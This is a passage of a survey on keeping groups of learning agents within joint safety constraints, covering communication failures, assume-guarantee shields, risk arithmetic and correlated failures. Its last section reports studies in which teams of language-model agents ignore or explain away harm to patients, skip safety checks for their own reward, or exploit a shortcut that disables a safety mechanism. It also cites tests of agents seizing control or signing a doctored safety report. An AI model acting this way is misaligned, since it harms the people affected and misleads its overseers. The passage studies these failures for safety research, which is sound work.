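SS-MARL makes the policy independent of the group's size. It represents agents, obstacles and goals as nodes in a graph, and links each agent to its goal and to everything within its range. For each link, a neural network turns the states of the two nodes into a message. The agent adds up its messages, weighted by importance scores from the network, and repeats this several times so that information from further away can reach it. The result has the same length however many neighbours the agent has. The central critics summarise the whole group in the same way.

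Du and colleagues update the policies one at a time, much as MACPO does, and extend its recovery step to several constraints per agent. If an update violates some of these constraints, the agent reduces a weighted sum of the costs that exceed their limits, with more weight on larger excesses. The safety proof reuses MACPO's cost bound, so it also omits how other agents' policy changes affect an agent's cost.

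In the main task, agents have to reach their goals without colliding, and each may have at most one collision per 100-step episode on average. Du and colleagues trained and tested separate policies for three, six and nine agents, which had average costs of 2.1, 4.1 and 7.0. They state that the nine-agent policy meets the limit, which makes sense if these costs are totals for the team, or about 0.7 to 0.8 collisions per agent. Even so, a typical episode with three agents had two collisions, so most episodes would break a rule against all collisions. All agents reached their goals in 100%, 93% and 3% of episodes. Recurrent versions of MACPO had higher costs and lower success rates for all three team sizes.

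The researchers then ran the policy trained with three agents in groups of up to 96, with 100 episodes for each size. More than 90% of runs succeeded, and agents had fewer than five collisions each. The success rate was only 3% when nine agents were trained together, perhaps because the transfer tests allowed 200 steps instead of 100 and because learning is easier in a small group. Training on a small group may therefore produce a better policy as well as use less computation.

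Safety didn't clearly transfer as well. The training limit equates to two collisions per agent in 200 steps, so a figure just under five would be more than twice the limit. SS-MARL did better than two other scalable methods, but one only penalises collisions and the other ignores constraints.

Du and colleagues enlarged the square in proportion to the number of agents, so the larger groups also weren't more crowded. An agent had on average only about 0.4 others within range in the training scenario and 0.6 in the largest test. This keeps the number of messages per agent almost constant, but the tests don't show how the policy would handle crowded conditions, where GCBF+ had difficulties.

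### Late, lost and false messages

All these savings assume that messages arrive. Even slightly old information can lead agents to violate a safety constraint. Suppose the two vehicles from the barrier example start from a standstill, 4 metres outside their required margin, and each drives as fast as its half of the condition allows. They never cross the margin if their measurements are current, but they end up about 16 centimetres inside it if the measurements are half a second old.

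Price consensus can also exceed the joint budget when messages fail in only one direction. In the earlier example of two agents with a budget of 8 units, a link that breaks in both directions is safe because each agent falls back on its equal share of 4. If only the messages to the first agent are lost, that agent enforces its share of 4 and its price settles at 0. The second agent keeps averaging its own price with that 0, so its price also stays close to 0 and it uses almost 8 units, which brings the total to nearly 12. A faulty first agent that always sends a price of 0 has the same effect on the second. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues assume a fixed network with two-way links and leave changing networks to future work.

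In Co2PO, an agent can't tell a lost warning from the absence of danger, whereas an agent that expects a message at every step would notice that one is missing. The trigger also depends on what the sender can see, so a car that doesn't notice the cyclist behind a lorry sends no warning, although another car may need to know where it is.

Few studies of constrained multi-agent learning directly test unreliable communication. The published tests of price consensus, Co2PO and SS-MARL don't include delayed, lost or corrupted messages. In the hardware tests of SS-MARL, groups of three and six small vehicles moved without collisions, but a motion capture system supplied their true positions, so the vehicles didn't depend on messages from one another. The closest exception seems to be a study of task assignment by Agorio and colleagues (2025), which Amaya-Corredor and colleagues cite for using prices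 over networks with random links. There seems to be no test with corrupted messages.

Research on learning without safety constraints has gone further. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) trains agents for unreliable communication and tests them in two settings, one where messages are lost through a random process and one where loss depends on distance. It reports task performance, but a team can keep most of its reward and still lose the one message that would have prevented a crash.

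Control theory provides guarantees, but for systems that are smaller or better understood. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025) derives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe that depends on the delay and on the rate of data loss in each direction. It covers one controller connected to one system. *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026) extends this line of work to systems with polynomial dynamics. It reports that no earlier work had studied delay and data loss together for such systems.

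*Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reverses the usual trigger by having an agent transmit when it predicts that its neighbours lack information they need to stay safe. The barrier accounts for old information by including the positions the others could have reached since their last message. In simulation, this kept the agents safe with 77.5% fewer messages than comparable strategies. A similar trigger could replace Co2PO's, but each agent would need to know how fast the others can move and what they last heard.

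*Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, recommends that groups with delays combine policies that take the delay into account with a safety filter or back-up controller. In the two-vehicle example, a filter could reduce the measured gap by the distance the vehicles might have closed since the last measurement. With a top closing speed of 4 metres per second and a delay of half a second, that is 2 metres. The vehicles would then stop well short of each other, even if the message was recent.

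Agents can also join or leave. If 100 buildings each enforce a hundredth of a power budget and ten more join with the same share, the shares add up to 110% of the budget until the buildings update them. Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues address this problem for systems with known models in *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2026). Their safety layer predicts each agent's motion and lets agents join or leave under a fixed protocol. If a change in the network makes some unsafe behaviour temporarily unavoidable, the layer guides the group back to safety. They tested it in simulation and on a platoon of miniature race cars.

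## When local constraint satisfaction makes the whole population safe

Researchers split a joint constraint C into local constraints C₁, …, Cₙ so that the following implication holds:

if every agent i satisfies Cᵢ, the group satisfies C

The implication is worth little on its own. If the agents can't satisfy all the local constraints at once, it is still true, but it never applies. A population of learning agents stays safe if four conditions hold:

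- The local constraints imply the joint one. Shares of 4 and 4 units imply a limit of 8 on the total, but shares of 5 and 5 don't.
- The agents can satisfy all the local constraints at once, and can continue to do so. A vehicle that has to accelerate away from neighbours on both sides can't.
- What each agent assumes about the others is true. A car that goes because another has committed to waiting is safe only if the other car waits.
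- These assumptions stay true while the agents learn. Agents that update simultaneously may each rely on the others' old policies and use the same safety margin twice.

For problems with finitely many states, Adalat and colleagues check by computer, before learning starts, that the local constraints imply the joint one and that the agents can keep satisfying them. For the second check, the algorithm starts with all states and removes those in which an agent has already broken its constraint. It also removes any state in which it can't give each agent a set of permitted actions such that every combination leads only to remaining states. Removing one state can make others fail this test, so the algorithm repeats it until no more states are removed. The split passes this check if the starting state remains. In operation, each agent must also be able to work out its permitted actions from what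 it observes.

Checking pairs of agents separately can miss conflicts between their constraints. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* describes "leaky corners", states in which each pair could still avoid a collision if it were alone, but the group can't avoid every collision. Finding these states without redoing the analysis for the whole group is an open problem. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners are built on the assumption that a conflict never involves more than two aircraft, and earlier planning usually keeps this true. The paper's method similarly uses a learned policy to keep agents out of situations with several close neighbours, and a safety filter to then handle the most urgent pair.

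### Promises between agents

Some local constraints are impossible to enforce unless agents can rely on one another. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of ten cars in a line, where every gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres. The obvious local constraint is for each car to keep the gap in front of it within that range, but a car in the middle can't guarantee this because the car behind may ram it. In their model, a collision leaves both cars stationary and uncontrollable, so the rammed car can't move away if the one in front reverses.

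Assume-guarantee reasoning solves this by letting each car assume that the car behind won't hit it. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so it needs no assumption to guarantee that it will keep its distance. The next car can rely on that guarantee when it gives its own, and so on up the line. Each car needs a shield based only on its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. In two case studies, splitting the problem this way cut the time for computing shields from hours to seconds, and the agents didn't have to communicate in operation.

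Promises that depend on each other in a circle are more dangerous. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each promises to stay in their lane as long as the other does. If both swerve into the middle at the same moment, they crash, but neither has broken their promise, because the other also left their lane.

The cars' promises to stay in their lanes become sound if each promise covers the next time step and depends only on what has happened so far. Both cars start in their lanes. If both have stayed there so far, both promises apply to the next step, so both cars stay in their lanes for that step, and the same is true of every later step. *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) uses a similar definition for continuous time, in which an agent must meet its guarantee at time t if its neighbours have met its assumptions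 from the start until t. Continuous time has no next step, so the two cars could still swerve at exactly the same instant. Requiring each guarantee to last slightly longer than its assumption prevents this.

Adalat and colleagues can allow circular promises because they check all of them together. In one of their test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, goes through to a goal. Until it gets there, the runner must always have a way back. Without promises, it may not enter either doorway, because another agent might step off its plate. If the other two agents promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, it can go through. In three of the six environments, including this one, no split without such promises could enforce the joint constraint. The algorithm has to search for suitable promises, and in the largest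 environments it considered up to 12,001 combinations and certified up to 390 as safe.

These promises hold throughout learning because shields enforce them, however much the agents' policies change. The algorithm may switch to a different set of promises that earns more reward, but only between episodes. If it switched during an episode, an agent could step off its plate while the runner was behind the door. An agent that only predicts what the others will do lacks this protection, because their next update can make its predictions wrong. Even with shields, the guarantee holds only if the model used in the check includes everything that can happen in the real environment.

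### Small risks add up

Learned policies rarely satisfy a constraint with certainty. If each of n agents independently violates its constraint with probability p, at least one agent does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 agents and p = 0.001, this is about 63%.

To keep the group's risk below a chosen level, the designer can use the union bound, which holds whether or not failures are independent:

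P(at least one failure) ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ

For a total risk of at most 1%, it is enough that each of 1,000 agents fails with probability 0.00001. If the constraint applies to pairs, as with collisions, the sum has one term per pair, and the limit for each is far lower:

| Agents | Group risk if each agent fails with probability 0.001 | Enough per agent for 1% overall | Enough per pair for 1% overall |
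|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.0001 | 0.000002 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.00001 | 0.00000002 |

The union bound is close to the true risk here. If 1,000 agents each fail independently with probability 0.00001, the group's risk is 0.995%, just below the bound of 1%. It is hard to show that an agent is this reliable. Even if it never fails in testing, the designer needs about 300,000 independent runs to conclude with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 0.00001. About 300 independent runs of the whole group without a failure would show with the same confidence that the group's risk is below 1%. That also amounts to 300,000 individual agent runs, but the group test covers interactions between agents as well.

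Safety rates that count agents, like those for GCBF+, give only a range for how often a group has a violation. If u is the average share of a group's n agents that are unsafe in a run, then between u and n × u of runs contain a violation, capped at 100%. In the line task of *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, 0.27% of agents were unsafe in teams of three, so between 0.27% and 0.81% of runs had a violation. With 1,000 agents, the same rate could mean a violation in anywhere from 0.27% to 100% of runs.

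Rates per pair are even less informative about the group. In the small teams of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 0.15% of pairs overlapped at each step. At the same rate, 1,000 agents would have about 750 overlapping pairs at any time.

A designer can constrain the group's risk directly instead of adding up separate risks. Tabas and colleagues extend their penalty of 1 for a violation to apply when any of several limits is exceeded, although their definition, as printed, applies it only when all the limits are exceeded at once.

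### Giving some agents more of the risk

The union bound limits only the sum of the risks, so the designer can divide that total unequally among the agents. Control engineers call this risk allocation. Suppose ten of 1,000 drones have to fly close to buildings, where extra caution slows them down a lot. The designer could allow each of these ten a risk of 0.0005 and each of the others 0.000005. The total is 0.00995, still below 1%. Halving the other drones' shares is enough to give these ten 50 times an equal share.

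As with power, the best division allows more risk to the agents that benefit most from it. The designer can start with equal shares, find agents that use less than their share, and pass the surplus to agents held back by their limit. A penalty for each unit of risk would achieve the same result if each agent could accurately estimate its own probability of failure, which is much harder than measuring its power use.

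*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) applies a similar idea to completing a task. It divides the task into steps, each with a time limit and a required probability of success. An optimiser chooses these probabilities so that the team reaches its overall target with as little further training as possible. If a policy has used up its training budget, the optimiser fixes that step's requirement at the success rate the policy has reached, and the other steps have to make up for any shortfall.

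In one test, agents that move like a chess king, knight and rook had to open gates so that the king could reach a throne. The king succeeded at its first step in 1% of trials and at its last in 55%, but both steps required a success rate of at least 97%. The algorithm changed the route and gave several steps to other pieces. The final plan had six steps, with estimated success rates of 99%, 100%, 98%, 100%, 100% and 99%. If these were guaranteed minimums, the team would succeed at least 96% of the time.

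Klukas and Neary point out that the values measured in test runs aren't guaranteed minimums, because the runs may not include the worst starting position for each step. Their method also avoids the hardest part of joint safety, which is interference between agents. Only one agent acts at a time, and they assume that the waiting agents don't interfere. In a swarm whose drones all move at once, one drone's manoeuvre can make another's task more dangerous, so nobody can measure the two risks separately and then add them.

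### Failures with a common cause

The union bound remains valid when failures are correlated, but it can greatly overstate the probability that any agent fails. Suppose 1,000 vehicles rely on the same positioning signal, which fails with probability 0.001 and makes all of them fail at once. The union bound puts an upper limit of 100% on the probability that at least one vehicle fails, but the true probability is 0.1%. It would be 63% if the vehicles failed independently at the same rate. The shared signal therefore makes it easier to satisfy a rule that no vehicle may fail.

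A common cause of failure is a serious disadvantage when the group can cope with a few failures. Suppose rescue crews can handle up to ten failed vehicles. If vehicles fail independently, more than ten fail about once in 100 million runs, but with a common cause, all 1,000 fail together once in 1,000 runs.

Agents that run copies of the same network can also make the same mistakes. Training one policy for all agents makes many methods practical for large groups, but it weakens the case for treating the agents' failures as independent.

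### More agents and unfamiliar partners

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) show how much safety can depend on the other agents present. They trained small racing drones in simulation on a 75-metre course with seven gates. Some policies learned to fly the course alone. When four copies of such a policy raced one another, they took the same line and collided at the first gate with 85% probability.

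Other policies learned in groups of four and observed their opponents. Those trained together almost never collided, because they had settled on different, compatible racing lines. But when each policy raced copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average before crashing. Each policy had learned to rely on assumptions about its training partners that did not hold for new ones.

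League play, which trains drones against earlier versions of themselves and policies trained in other ways, made their safety depend less on whether their partners were familiar. Safety still declined in larger groups. The drones completed about 90% of the race with four competitors, the number used in training, but only 56% with eight.

The league-play policy also flew real drones. It completed every race with two or three drones and 91% of the distance with four. The four-drone figure comes from 12 flights in three races. At least two of those flights must have ended early, so at least one race wasn't safe for the whole group. In races with three drones and a champion human pilot, the drones completed 92% of the distance and the pilot 58%. No drone collided with the pilot in those races, though one did in a one-on-one race.

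In *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, a 2025 study, the number of collision violations also rose as the group grew from two to four agents. Part of this rise comes from the test itself, because randomly placed agents are more likely to start in an unsafe position when there are more of them. More cautious filters reduced the number of violations at every group size. The extra caution hardly affected task performance with two or three agents, but it did with four.

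Mixed traffic is harder because human drivers follow no learned policy. *Trust-MARL* (2025) simulates vehicles merging onto a motorway at 900 vehicles per hour. With only human drivers, 10.5% of merges ended in a conflict. Collision rates fell as the share of automated vehicles rose, to 5.2% with full automation under fixed rules and to 2.5% with the paper's learning method. If merges are independent, a 2.5% rate still means a 92% chance of at least one collision in 100 merges. The human drivers are also simulated, so the study doesn't show how people would react to the automated vehicles.

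### Agents that break the rules

If one agent ignores its local constraint, the implication no longer guarantees anything, but the group may still be safe because there is some margin left. Several such agents can do more harm together than the sum of what each would do alone. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this difference as

Δ(joint) − Σᵢ Δᵢ

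where Δ(joint) is the increase in safety cost when all compromised agents deviate, and Δᵢ is the increase when only agent i does. Suppose nine ships are in a zone with room for ten, and three more are under orders to stay out. If any one of them enters, the zone is full but within its limit, so each Δᵢ is 0. If all three enter, the zone is two ships over. The difference is 2, and testing the ships one at a time would never reveal the problem.

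When some agents break their local constraints, the others can sometimes compensate. The paper proves that, near points where the other agents' actions affect the safety cost, they have a response that reduces the extra cost. This result is only local, and if many agents break their constraints, the others may be unable to compensate fully. Suppose 100 buildings may use 800 kW in total, or 8 kW each, but ten of them use 20 kW each. The other 90 can keep the group within its limit by cutting their use to about 6.7 kW each. If 40 buildings use 20 kW each, they use the entire 800 kW, and the other 60 would have to use nothing.

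Whether compliant buildings compensate for the others depends on how the designer divided the budget. With fixed shares, the 90 compliant buildings continue to use 8 kW each, and the total reaches 920 kW. A central controller that measures the total would raise the price until the compliant buildings dropped far enough below 8 kW to bring the total back within the limit.

### When every device switches on at once

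A group can exceed a joint limit even when each member stays within its own limit. Suppose 1,000 homes each have a car charger limited to 7 kW, and their shared transformer can supply 2,000 kW. Each car charges for three hours at some point in a twelve-hour night. If the starting times are spread evenly and independently, about 250 cars charge at any moment, drawing 1,750 kW, and demand exceeds 2,000 kW only about 0.5% of the time. But if the electricity company introduces a cheap tariff from midnight and all the chargers start then, they draw 7,000 kW, three and a half times what the transformer can supply.

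The chargers' individual limits never guaranteed the joint limit, since 1,000 chargers at 7 kW each can draw 7,000 kW, far more than 2,000 kW. The transformer was safe because people charged at different times, which no constraint required them to do. Learning agents are particularly likely to break such a pattern, because if each one learns to lower its owner's bill, they will all learn to charge during the same cheap hours.

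Tabas and colleagues describe this risk for building controllers, which can violate a network's voltage or power limits if nobody coordinates them. The risk motivates their method, which they test in simulation, but they don't report an incident from a real network. They add that even smart meters usually exchange information with the electricity company only a few times a day, too rarely to correct a sudden peak.

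Fixed shares that add up to the limit would prevent the overload, as they did in the district that Amaya-Corredor and colleagues simulated. With 2,000 kW for 1,000 homes, each car would get 2 kW and need 10.5 hours to charge 21 kWh instead of the previous three hours, which still fits into the twelve-hour night. Prices could let drivers in a hurry charge faster, but a fall in price can cause a new peak if all chargers respond at once.

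### Teams of language models

Agents built on large language models can also form an unsafe team even when each is safe on its own. Developers train each model to behave safely alone, then several copies work together. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) found that such teams achieved better business results than single agents but followed their developers' specifications less closely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

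In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, the program had to treat at least 27 to reach the safety goal. That brings the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the goals.

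The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The difference was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Results on one task didn't predict those on another. For example, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models on a different task.

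Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program harmed patients. When they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Each programmer could complete its part correctly, but no part included the safety of the whole program, so completing every part didn't guarantee that the program was safe.

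Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and for one programmer to take responsibility for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code.

These agents didn't learn during the task, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about reinforcement learners. The cause of the gap is still relevant to them, because an agent rewarded only for its own part has no reason to learn about harm that arises when the parts are combined.

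*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies that incentive more directly. Two agents each choose an option, and one of the options is secretly unsafe. Only an agent's partner can find out which, by incurring a cost k and giving up a small task of its own worth 0.35. Each agent earns 0.15 for choosing correctly and another 0.50 if both do. Without a warning, an agent that picks the most attractive option picks the unsafe one.

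Each agent earns 0.65 − k if both investigate and 0.35 if neither does, so investigating is better for the pair as long as k is below 0.30. But an agent whose partner investigates can earn 0.50 by doing its own task instead, so once k exceeds 0.15 it gains by leaving its partner without a warning.

As k rose from 0 to 0.40, Claude Opus 4.8 went from investigating in 100% of cases to 13%. The share of agents that earned the local reward rose from 0% to 87%, while team success fell from 93% to 0%. At k = 0.40, not investigating also gives the pair a higher total score, so the score itself puts too little weight on safety. A separate experiment isolated the conflict between an agent's own interest and the team's. Investigating was better for the team in both cases tested, but GPT-5.6 Sol always investigated when doing so was slightly better for itself and never when it was slightly worse. Claude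 Fable 5 investigated in 98% of the cases where it lost by doing so. A reinforcement learner that maximises its own reward should behave like Sol.

Malenfant also found that a team can perform well even when its safety mechanism is broken. Automatic prompt optimization raised Muse Spark 1.1's team success from 22% to 100%, while the share of agents that investigated fell from 51% to 0.3%. The model had learned that the most attractive option was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant changed this pattern, team success fell to 12.5% and then to 0%. Reinforcement learners could find similar shortcuts, so tests of joint safety should also vary the conditions a shortcut might depend on.

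Some evidence points in the other direction. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains a language model by reinforcement learning with rewards for the whole group, so it is closer to the methods for robots and buildings. In its safety tests, no agent took control from humans or joined a cyberattack. At every stage of training, at least 99% of the agents acting as engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. But these figures are for individual decisions. If one signature is enough to release the report, and 100 engineers decide independently with a 1% chance of signing, the probability that at least one signs is 63%.
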